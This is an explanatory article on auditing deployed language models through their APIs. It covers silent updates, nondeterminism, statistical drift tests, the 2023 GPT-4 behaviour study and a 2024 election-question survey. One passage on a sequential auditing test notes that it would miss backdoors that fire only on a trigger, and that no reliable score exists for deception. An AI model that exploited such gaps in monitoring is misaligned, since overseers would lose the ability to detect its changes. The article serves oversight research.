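# Testing deployed AI models from outside: behavioural tests and drift monitoring through production APIs, and the access rules that govern them

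## What an outsider can see through a model API

Companies that develop large language models sell access to them through application programming interfaces, or APIs. A customer's program sends text to the company's servers, a model generates a reply, and the customer pays by the token (the unit of text a model processes, which is a word or part of one). Anyone with an account can do this, including outside researchers, who use the API to measure how a released model behaves and to notice when its behaviour changes.

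The production API is the interface that ordinary customers use, as opposed to any special version that a company prepares for invited testers. A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, serves models it developed itself, while a host, such as Together AI or Groq, serves models that others developed. Several companies can therefore sell the same model, and each combination of a model, a company and an address is called an endpoint.

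Much independent knowledge of deployed AI systems comes from querying them through an API. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and they argue that this is too little for real assurance. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Researchers call it drift when a deployed system's answers to the same prompts change over time.

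### The path of a request

A researcher who wants to know how a model answers "Is a tomato a fruit?" sends the model's name, one or more messages, and some settings through a program. Each message has a role. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response*, instructions in the "developer" or "system" role take precedence over those in the "user" role. The researcher can write her own system instructions, but the provider can add others, which she cannot read.

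Many providers also run classifiers, smaller models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that the safety classifiers decline returns an HTTP success code, and only a field called "stop_reason" marks it as a refusal. A script that checks only for error codes will record the refusal as an answer. Customers can also switch on a fallback that retries declined requests on a different model. If they do, a test log may mix answers from two models.

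Settings that the researcher doesn't specify can also affect test results. Claude Opus 5.5 has an "effort" setting that controls how much hidden reasoning the model produces before it answers. The default is medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it was high. If a script doesn't set effort, switching the model name from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also lowers the effort level.

The provider's software then sends the request to one of many machines, and possibly to one of several variants of the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation and API responses of nine providers and seven hosts and found none that discloses which route a request took.

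The chosen machine generates the answer one token at a time and returns it with some metadata. In a sample response from Microsoft's documentation, the metadata includes the model name "o1-2024-12-17", a "system fingerprint" (a short code) and the results of content filters for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It also lists 20 tokens in the prompt and 1,843 in the completion, including 448 of hidden reasoning. OpenAI offers the fingerprint to help customers track changes in its systems, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes.

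The provider reports all of this metadata itself. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way for a customer to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a model name are the ones the provider evaluated.

### What can change behind an unchanged name

Abraham and Bucknall sort the possible changes into three layers. The model layer holds the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A company can change them through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory and money). Together AI, for example, says it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format. Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

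The system layer around the model consists of system prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, tools, routing rules, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and the budget for hidden reasoning. A few sentences in a system prompt can sharply alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's model Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI and its staff blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

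The surface layer is the product through which a person reaches the model. A chatbot app and an API may run different versions, prompts or filters under the same model family name, and an app may switch models mid-conversation. The Grok incidents involved the version on X, so a tester monitoring xAI's API would probably have missed them. Behaviour can also vary by host. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

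A model name may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version, or a snapshot, which the provider promises not to change. That promise usually covers the model layer, and much can still change above it. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update when it affects users' experience of the system and the provider has not disclosed it for a named version and date.

Disclosed changes can complicate a test too. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic began to watermark text from existing models without renaming them. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among these models on 3 November. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), the watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which subtly influences the choice of tokens. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text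 watermark works* (2026) that it has no practical effect on quality or content. Even if that is right, texts collected in October and November come from somewhat different processes. On Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may also be absent when a request changes the default sampling settings, which testers are more likely to do than ordinary customers.

### From scores to tokens

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, then

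$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Suppose that only three tokens could begin the answer to the tomato question, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Score | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 50.6% | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% |
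| No | 1 | 30.7% | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| Both | 0 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 1.6% | about 0% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The sampling formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so at that setting software picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

Some APIs can also return logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities at *T* = 1. Here they are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The researcher can see from one such response how much more likely "Yes" is than the alternatives, whereas from text alone she would have to ask the question many times and count the answers.

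Testers like temperature zero because it removes the deliberate randomness from sampling, but providers do not always allow it. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets a temperature, according to Anthropic's release notes. OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to hundreds of models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, so a tester may record a temperature of zero when the model used a different one. Users report in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the smaller GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

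### Why identical requests get different answers

Even where temperature zero works, the same request can produce different answers on the same model. The problem starts with rounding, because computers store numbers to a limited precision and the order in which they add numbers can therefore change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a user's summary on the same forum of a blog post with that title, gives an extreme example in which a computer adds 10<sup>20</sup> to 0.1, then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, and gets 0. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

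Rounding alone would give the same error every time if the order of additions stayed the same. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and collaborators explain why the order changes. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the software chooses its order of additions partly by the size and shape of the batch. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they name varying load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason nearly all endpoints give inconsistent answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise explains that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but customers can't control which batch their requests join.

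The resulting differences are tiny, often in the last bit of a number, and usually the leading token stays in the lead. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) locates the damage where the top two scores lie close together. In the tomato example, "Yes" at 2 and "No" at 1 are safe. If "No" had scored 1.9999, an error of 0.0002 in its favour would reverse the answer, and every later token would then follow from a different opening. (Some monitoring methods search for such near-ties, called border inputs, on purpose.)

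Batching is one of several reasons identical requests can get different answers. Successive requests often go to different processors. Servers also store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect of this reuse by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, to open-weight models on rented graphics cards. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and logprob in all ten configurations. With it on, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from the recomputed version in 37.4 per cent of test episodes at 16-bit precision and 82.5 per cent at four-bit.

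Those percentages should not be applied to a single question on a commercial API. Each episode was a long task averaging about ten requests, which gave a small discrepancy many chances to appear, and large providers run different software. The same mechanism does apply in principle. The contents of the server's store affect the answer, and no field in the request controls them.

Anyone who can see logprobs (the log probabilities of tokens) can observe non-determinism in a production API. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of each returned token fluctuated around an average. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues for studying non-determinism as small shifts in token probabilities, because these shifts also affect answers at higher temperatures, where identical text is not expected.

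A screenshot of two different answers to one prompt does not prove that the model was updated. Two identical answers are also weak evidence that it wasn't, because greedy decoding would return "Yes" both times even if the probability of "Yes" had fallen from 90 to 60 per cent.

### Comparing two samples

A tester has to compare distributions, meaning the full range of answers each system gives and how often it gives each one. The standard method is the two-sample test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) adapted to language-model APIs in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester fixes a set of prompts and collects answers from a reference, with distribution *P*, and from the endpoint in question, with distribution *Q*. The test measures how surprising the collected answers would be under the null hypothesis that *P* = *Q*.

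Suppose the researcher asks the tomato question 20 times on Monday, at temperature 1, and gets "Yes" 14 times. On Friday she gets "Yes" 7 times out of 20. To judge the gap she can run a permutation test. She pools the 40 answers, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of 20 and notes the difference in the number of "Yes" answers, then repeats this thousands of times. If nothing changed between the two days, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" are arbitrary, and the real gap should look like an ordinary shuffled one. In symbols, with *S* for the observed gap and *S*<sup>(b)</sup> for the gap in shuffle number *b* out of *B*,

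$$\hat p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)}\ge S\}$$

which is simply the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value. For 14 against 7 it comes to about 5.6 per cent, so a researcher who had set her threshold at the customary 5 per cent could not report a change, however striking the drop looks. With 28 out of 40 against 14 out of 40, the same proportions, the p-value falls well below 1 per cent.

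The significance threshold sets the rate of false alarms, which are reports of a change when there was none. At a threshold of 5 per cent, a monitor that tests an unchanged endpoint every hour will raise an average of 1.2 false alarms a day. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change. It rises with the number of samples and the size of the change, and falls with a stricter threshold. A finding of no change therefore means little unless the tester also reports how large a change the test could have detected.

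A test's statistical power also depends on what the tester measures. Gao and colleagues point out that a test which scores only right and wrong answers can miss a real difference between *P* and *Q*, because two systems can have the same accuracy and still differ in much of what they write. Counting exact matches between whole answers would in theory reveal any difference, but long answers rarely repeat word for word, so a small sample may contain no matches. They prefer to compare answers position by position.

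Timing also matters, at least for tests on logprobs, where the randomness of sampling does not hide small numerical effects. If the researcher collects one sample at night and the other at a busy hour, she may detect a difference in server load rather than a change in the model. Spreading both samples over the day is a simple precaution.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much a tester can investigate depends on what the provider lets her see. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and Brundage and colleagues define the two highest levels for AI.

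| Access | What the tester gets | What she can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text in response to prompts | How often does the system refuse, err or favour one answer? Has that frequency changed? |
| Grey-box | Also some internal values, such as logprobs or the full reasoning text | How close was a different answer? Have the probabilities moved before the text shows it? |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and all internal components | Are these the weights that the provider evaluated? Which part of the model produces the behaviour? |

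A production API gives black-box access and sometimes a little more. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities (logprobs) on request, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Reasoning text is harder to get. OpenAI's interface can return it in encrypted form for reuse in later requests. Anthropic leaves it out by default on Claude Opus 5.5, and its classifiers may block a prompt that pushes the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer.

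When a model's weights are public, a tester can have white-box access to the model but only black-box access to a company's endpoint for it. Some tests use both kinds of access. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single completion per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a copy on the tester's own machine. It then checks where the endpoint's tokens rank among the probabilities the local copy assigns. The endpoint only needs to return text.

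An auditor with white-box access who inspects a model's weights at the company's office still needs evidence that the production servers run only those weights. Brundage and colleagues list hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its configuration, as one way to provide it.

### Three questions to keep apart

Studies of production APIs answer three different questions, which people often confuse when they report that a model has changed. The first is whether anything has changed. To answer it, the tester compares an endpoint with its own past behaviour and looks for any difference. Chauvin and colleagues work this way and deliberately do not distinguish between causes, so new weights, a new system prompt and a move to other processors all count as changes. Such a test can be very sensitive, so it may raise an alarm over a difference that no user would care about.

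Another question is whether a behaviour that matters has changed, such as the refusal rate or the accuracy of medical advice. Testing this requires deciding what matters, choosing prompts that represent it and scoring the answers. Answering one question does not answer the other. In a side experiment with school mathematics, *Same Request, Different Answer* found that switching between stored and recomputed results turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. A sensitive monitor would detect that difference even though an accuracy benchmark would not.

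To check whether an endpoint serves the model it is said to serve, a tester needs a reference that she trusts for independent reasons. If the model is open-weight, she can download the weights and run them herself. Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so the best available reference is an earlier sample from the same API or a sample from another company that sells the same model. A match shows that the endpoint is consistent with that sample, but it doesn't show that either one comes from the version the provider tested for safety.

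## Repeating the same questions: GPT-4 in 2023 and chatbots in the 2024 US election

A tester can check whether a behaviour that matters has changed by asking a model the same questions twice, some time apart, and scoring both sets of answers. Three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley did this with GPT-4 in 2023, and many readers drew a conclusion that the data didn't support. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a larger group put more than 12,000 questions to a dozen models, most of them daily, and could explain only one of the three sudden shifts it highlighted.

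### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API as dated snapshots, so the study did not uncover a secret change to a model. Newer models have long since replaced these, and the scores are no longer relevant to customers choosing a model. The study is still worth knowing because of the argument over what it measured.

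The researchers sent each prompt as a plain user message, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1. They picked eight tasks whose answers are fairly easy to score. The table gives the results from the final preprint, dated October 2023.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 numbers) | Accuracy | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
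| How many "happy" numbers lie in this interval? (500 intervals) | Accuracy | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | Answered directly | 97.6% → 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Runs and passes the tests as delivered | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Questions that need several look-ups in Wikipedia | Exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
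| US medical licensing exam | Accuracy | 86.6% → 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | up 2 points | up 2 points |

(A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For 13, the sums are 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1 + 0 = 1.) The preprint's figures are slightly inconsistent. A second table lists June GPT-4 at 49.6 per cent on the primes and March GPT-3.5 at 56.8, but neither difference affects the argument.

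The researchers also recorded the length of each answer and the mismatch, the share of questions on which the two versions gave different final answers. Mismatch captures changes that cancel out in an average. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. As many as 8.2 per cent may have gone from right to wrong while 4 per cent went from wrong to right. A hospital that had checked the March version question by question would have had to repeat the check on the later version.

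Some answers would have changed anyway because of the randomness in sampling. To measure this, the researchers put the opinion questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Between the two runs, 2.8 per cent of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0 per cent of the June version's. Between March and June, 27 per cent of the opinions changed, so most of that difference can't be noise. A mismatch figure is hard to interpret without running the same version twice, which takes little extra work.

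### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou thought it very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), made the most detailed objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do under some prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does under a particular prompt. Models acquire capabilities mostly in pre-training, which is so expensive that a company does it once per model. Fine-tuning afterwards is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. Behaviour should therefore change a lot between versions and capability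 only a little, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the study that contradicted this.

Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the first version of the preprint, which covered four tasks and whose primality test used only 500 numbers, all of them prime. That version reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. A program that always answers "yes" would get full marks on such a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that March GPT-4 nearly always called a number prime, while June GPT-4 nearly always called it composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and only the default guess had changed between March and June.

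Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, which reduced the fall in accuracy to one from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. The revised paper confirms half of the objection, reporting that June GPT-4 called almost 99 per cent of all the numbers composite. It scored 51.1 per cent because it gave nearly the same answer every time on a test split evenly between primes and composites.

The March score is harder to interpret. If the March version had called nearly every number prime, it would have scored about 50 per cent on the balanced set, but it scored 84. The two groups had used different composites, however. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that nobody could identify a composite from its last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs evenly from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 per cent of those are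 even or end in 5. Someone who called a number composite only if it was even or ended in 5 would score 83.7 per cent on the revised test.

That is very close to 84.0, which may be a coincidence. When the researchers read March GPT-4's working on eight numbers, they judged the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. But Narayanan and Kapoor had found that, in the same kind of working, the model would list every prime it needed to try and then say none was a factor without doing any division. The last-digit rule and real arithmetic would produce nearly the same accuracy figure, so that figure can't show whether the model did the arithmetic, though a test set with harder composites could have.

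What did change, and both sides agree on it, is that June GPT-4 stopped reasoning aloud. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version 3.9, about enough for "[No]". The revised paper measures how much this matters by also asking the questions without the instruction to reason:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March | June |
|---|---|---|
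| Happy numbers, told to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, not told to | 27.0% | 32.0% |

The March version is far ahead with the instruction but slightly behind the June version without it. This is what one would expect if the June version could still do the sums but no longer responded to that wording, though it isn't proof, because nobody in the study found a wording that brought the reasoning back. In slides from October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability, and asked whether a test like this measures the model or the prompt.

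Their complaint about the programming test held up better. The first preprint had reported that GPT-4's code mostly stopped running. But the June version had begun to wrap its code in the punctuation that makes a chat window display it as code, which the automatic judge rejected. In the revision, Chen and colleagues stripped out everything that wasn't code and scored the answers again. The reported decline became an improvement between the two versions, from 52 per cent to 70 per cent. That improvement is uncertain, because it is a rise from 26 problems out of 50 to 35, and a permutation test that treats the two sets as separate samples gives a p-value of about 10 per cent.

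Formatting can also make a model's improvement look larger than it is. This at least partly explains why GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. The software that ran the searches expected replies in a fixed format, and it returned an error when March GPT-4 did not follow the format, even where the model had found the right answer. A section that the researchers added on instruction-following has a similar weakness. It reports that GPT-4's compliance with a request to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent. The June version did use the brackets, but it capitalised the first letter of the answer.

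The revision addresses the worst flaw in the primes test and the scoring of the code, and it strengthens the case that behaviour changed. It doesn't show that a capability was lost, and the paper's title refers only to "behavior". I would not dismiss the finding for that reason, and neither did its critics. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer whose program breaks gets little comfort from hearing that a different prompt would have worked. *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper in 2024 (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*).

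The distinction limits every test of this kind. A tester can prove that a model has an ability by finding one prompt that reliably brings it out, but she can't prove from outside that an ability has gone, because a prompt she hasn't tried might still work. She also can't check the assumption that the provider kept the same pre-trained model. She can still report that a stated prompt, scored by a stated rule, produced one result in March and another in June.

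### Four months of election questions

Two snapshots can show that a model's answers changed, but not when they changed or how much they ordinarily vary. Measuring that requires asking the same questions repeatedly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, queried 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". With 32 control questions, this made 12,638 prompts. They repeated most of the prompts daily and the rest weekly, at a cost of about $33,500 on top of research credits.

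The design tries to separate changes in the models from changes in the news. The researchers sorted their questions into three types:

| Type | Number | Example | What a change in the answers may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | 158 | What are the key dates in the election process? | A change to the model or the system around it |
| Exogenous | 415 | What controversies surround this candidate? | The same, or events in the campaign |
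| Baseline | 32 | School mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions from existing benchmarks | A change to the system that has nothing to do with elections |

The researchers also sorted the models by whether they searched the web when answering. Eight were offline: three Claude models, four GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro. An offline model can't pick up news unless its provider changes it. Perplexity's model had web search built in, and the researchers made three more online systems by connecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google. They also put the questions to Google itself every day.

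The researchers queried the alias for OpenAI and Google because they wanted whatever version customers were getting. Anthropic's API had no such alias, so they used dated snapshots of its models. They set the temperature to zero for the offline models, told them to answer in at most 100 words, and cut every answer off after 128 tokens to save money. They used the API throughout because chatbot apps had tight usage limits and remembered earlier conversations. The results therefore don't directly describe what voters saw in the apps.

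Comparing thousands of free-text answers requires some way to turn them into numbers. The researchers used a small language model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each question they averaged the embeddings over the whole period, and then measured how far each day's answer lay from that average. If **u** is the day's embedding and **v** the average, the cosine distance is

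$$d=1-\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaging it over a category of questions gives one line per model. A lasting jump in the line means that the answers changed and stayed changed. The jump doesn't show what changed or whether a voter would care, so the researchers had to go back and read the answers.

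The researchers could also infer election forecasts from the same archive. Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers had also asked how various groups of voters would answer exit polls. If a model's forecast for all voters roughly matches a weighted average of its forecasts for Harris, Trump and Biden voters, the weights imply an election result. GPT-4o's implied result favoured Trump on some poll questions and Harris on others. On one question no weights worked, because GPT-4o predicted that a smaller share of all voters than of any of the three groups would expect a better life for the next generation.

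### What shifted, and what could explain it

Cen and colleagues point to three jumps in the offline models, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October.

A model update explains the October jump. Between 2 and 3 October, the alias "gpt-4o" moved from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one, and GPT-4o is the only offline model whose line shows the jump. This is a check on the whole method, because it shows that the survey can detect a real model update on the right day.

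On 3 September, the responses of several Claude and GPT models changed abruptly. The change was prominent in questions about predictions and exit polls but absent from questions about the election process. Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't show it. The wording changed only slightly. When asked to split the popular vote by gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had typically begun by saying that an accurate prediction was impossible, but afterwards it typically apologised first and then declined. The researchers could not find a cause. They conclude that outside events can't explain the change, because the models were offline.

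The remaining explanations are a change by the providers or a change in the researchers' own setup. For the providers to be responsible, two rival companies would have had to change several models on the same day, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a dated snapshot that Anthropic was not supposed to alter. According to a footnote in the paper, the survey used a different Perplexity model from 3 September onwards. If the team edited its script that day to make the switch, it may have altered something else that affected the Claude and GPT requests. This is only a guess, and the paper doesn't discuss it, but when competitors' models shift together, a tester should check her own software first. A copy of every request exactly as sent would show whether the requests had changed.

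The jump on 24 September is also unexplained. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it appeared in the exogenous questions but not in the endogenous ones. On 23 September the model had described a forecast for Harris as a net unfavourable rating, and the next day it wrote of "the challenges she faces in public perception". It declined to split the vote by income on both 24 and 25 September, but on the 25th it added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic and higher-income voters Republican. A change to the provider's election safeguards could produce this pattern, but so could other things, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

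Between the jumps, the lines fluctuate, most for Gemini 1.0 Pro and least for Claude 3 Haiku. Cen and colleagues found this puzzling because they assumed that a temperature of zero ruled out randomness inside the model, but rounding and batching can still make outputs vary. Those effects may well explain much of the fluctuation, though nobody has tested that on this dataset.

The answers from GPT-4o with web search appeared to change abruptly around 11 and 12 October, on both endogenous and exogenous questions. When the researchers read them, they found that more were incomplete. The system often began by restating the question and reached the 128-token limit, set to save money, before it gave an answer. The same limit probably made Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search look steadier than it was, because truncated preambles resemble one another.

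The researchers also compared the adjectives the models attached to each candidate before and after 5 August, when Harris became the Democratic nominee. Biden's relative scores fell on every trait except "incompetent". Trump gained most of what Biden lost on "competent" and "trustworthy", while Harris gained most of what Biden lost on "compassionate" and "likable". The researchers warn against attributing these changes to the nomination, since too much else happened in the same weeks.

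### How many questions a comparison needs

Cen and colleagues identified the jumps they report from graphs, where the shaded bands show the spread across questions, not confidence intervals. A tester who wants to claim that accuracy fell or refusals rose needs to decide beforehand how many questions to ask.

Suppose that a model used to answer 80 per cent of some kind of question correctly, and a fall to 75 per cent would matter. The tester puts *n* questions to each version. Luck alone will make the measured difference vary from one sample to the next, with a standard error of

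$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.80 and *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.75. To count as significant at the 5 per cent level, a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80 per cent of the time, which is the usual target for power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

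$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.75\times0.25)}{(0.80-0.75)^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

for each version, or about 2,180 answers in all. The squared difference in the denominator makes small changes very expensive to detect:

| True fall in accuracy | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |
| 80% to 79% | about 25,600 |

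The programming test in the GPT-4 study had 50 questions. With that many, a tester could reliably detect a fall from 80 per cent only if it reached about 55 per cent or lower.

The formula assumes that the two versions get different questions. If they get the same ones, the tester can look only at the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. When these make up 12 per cent of the set, about 375 questions in total are enough to detect the same five-point fall. This is a good reason to keep a fixed set, as both studies did. More questions are needed if many answers change between runs of the same version, so it is worth running one version twice first to check.

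### Testing every day

The calculation covers a single comparison. If a monitor repeats it every day at a 5 per cent threshold, with fresh questions and no real change, the probability of at least one false alarm in *k* days is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>. That is 51 per cent after two weeks and 79 per cent after 30 days, and it would have been 99.7 per cent over the 113 days of the election study.

Pooling each day's answers with all the earlier ones and testing again doesn't solve the problem. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the false-alarm rate grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 19 per cent after ten evenly spaced tests. The tester could correct for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of days she plans to test. For 113 days, she would need about 2,600 questions a day instead of 1,090 to keep the same power, and she would have to decide in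 advance when to stop.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that the tester can check as often as she likes. She chooses a behaviour and a way to score it from 0 to 1, such as a program that rates how toxic a text is. She sends each prompt to the baseline model and the current one, and scores both answers. Then she bets imaginary money that the two models behave differently.

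She starts with a stake of 1. A small neural network, φ, looks at past scores and learns which ones are more typical of the baseline. Each new pair of scores, *b* from the baseline and *b*′ from the current model, multiplies the stake by

$$S=\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

With ε set to zero for now, if the network assigns 0.2 to the baseline's score and −0.1 to the current model's, the stake grows by a factor of 1.3. If the two scores were swapped, the stake would shrink to 0.7 of its size. When the models behave alike, both orders are equally likely and the average factor is exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make money. When the models differ, the network learns how, and the stake tends to grow. The network may learn only from earlier pairs, because a bettor who had seen the result could always win.

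The tester reports a change once the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate she will accept. For a rate of 5 per cent the stake must reach 20, which takes 12 wins in a row if each win multiplies it by 1.3. A player in a fair game who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long she plays, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The limit covers the entire run, so the tester can check the stake after every prompt and stop whenever she wants.

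The other parameter, ε, sets how much change to tolerate. Dividing by *e*<sup>ε</sup> reduces the return on every bet, so the stake can grow steadily only if the models differ enough to make up for the reduction. An outside auditor who wants to detect any change at all sets ε to zero.

Richter and colleagues tried the strict version on three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral). They fine-tuned each model to remove its safety training, saving ten versions along the way. The test compared each version with the original on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For Llama 3, it detected even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts in almost 80 per cent of runs, and it detected the more altered ones sooner. When the researchers compared each original with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. They ran only 24 of these comparisons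 per model, so that rate means at most one false alarm for each, and the theorem is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the experiment.

For the tolerant version of the test, the researchers trained Llama 3 further on five groups of ordinary tasks separately. All five resulting models were more toxic on average. The worst was trained on a mixture of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it differed more from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038, the difference made by changing the sampling settings alone, the test flagged all five models every time. As the researchers raised ε towards each model's true difference, the test flagged that model less often, as a tolerant test should.

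The translation experiment was easier. The researchers set ε to 0.0072, the difference between giving Llama 3 a bare request and giving it a few worked examples first. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, on translation from English into Spanish and French. The test detected the difference between the models in nearly every run after 100 samples. Aya's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 0.297 against Llama's 0.168, a gap that would be hard to miss with any method.

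These experiments left out some problems of monitoring a commercial API. The procedure sends every prompt to both the baseline and the current model, but the provider may have withdrawn the baseline. A tester would have to collect a few thousand baseline answers while the model was still available, then use them up during the test. The test also compares two fixed systems. If an endpoint behaves normally for two months and then changes, the stake may have dwindled by then and need time to recover. Restarting the test every month would avoid this, but each restart carries its own 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

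The method's results also depend on which behaviour is monitored. Richter and colleagues note that it will not find an isolated change such as a backdoor, which appears only on prompts containing a particular trigger, and that nobody has a reliable score for behaviours such as deception. A toxicity monitor would also not have detected that GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning about prime numbers.

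## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the customer requested and paid for. Companies have a motive to do this because customers can't see which model they are getting. To detect it, a tester compares the endpoint with a trusted reference, since comparing the endpoint with its own past can't reveal a substitution that has been in place from the first day.

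### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

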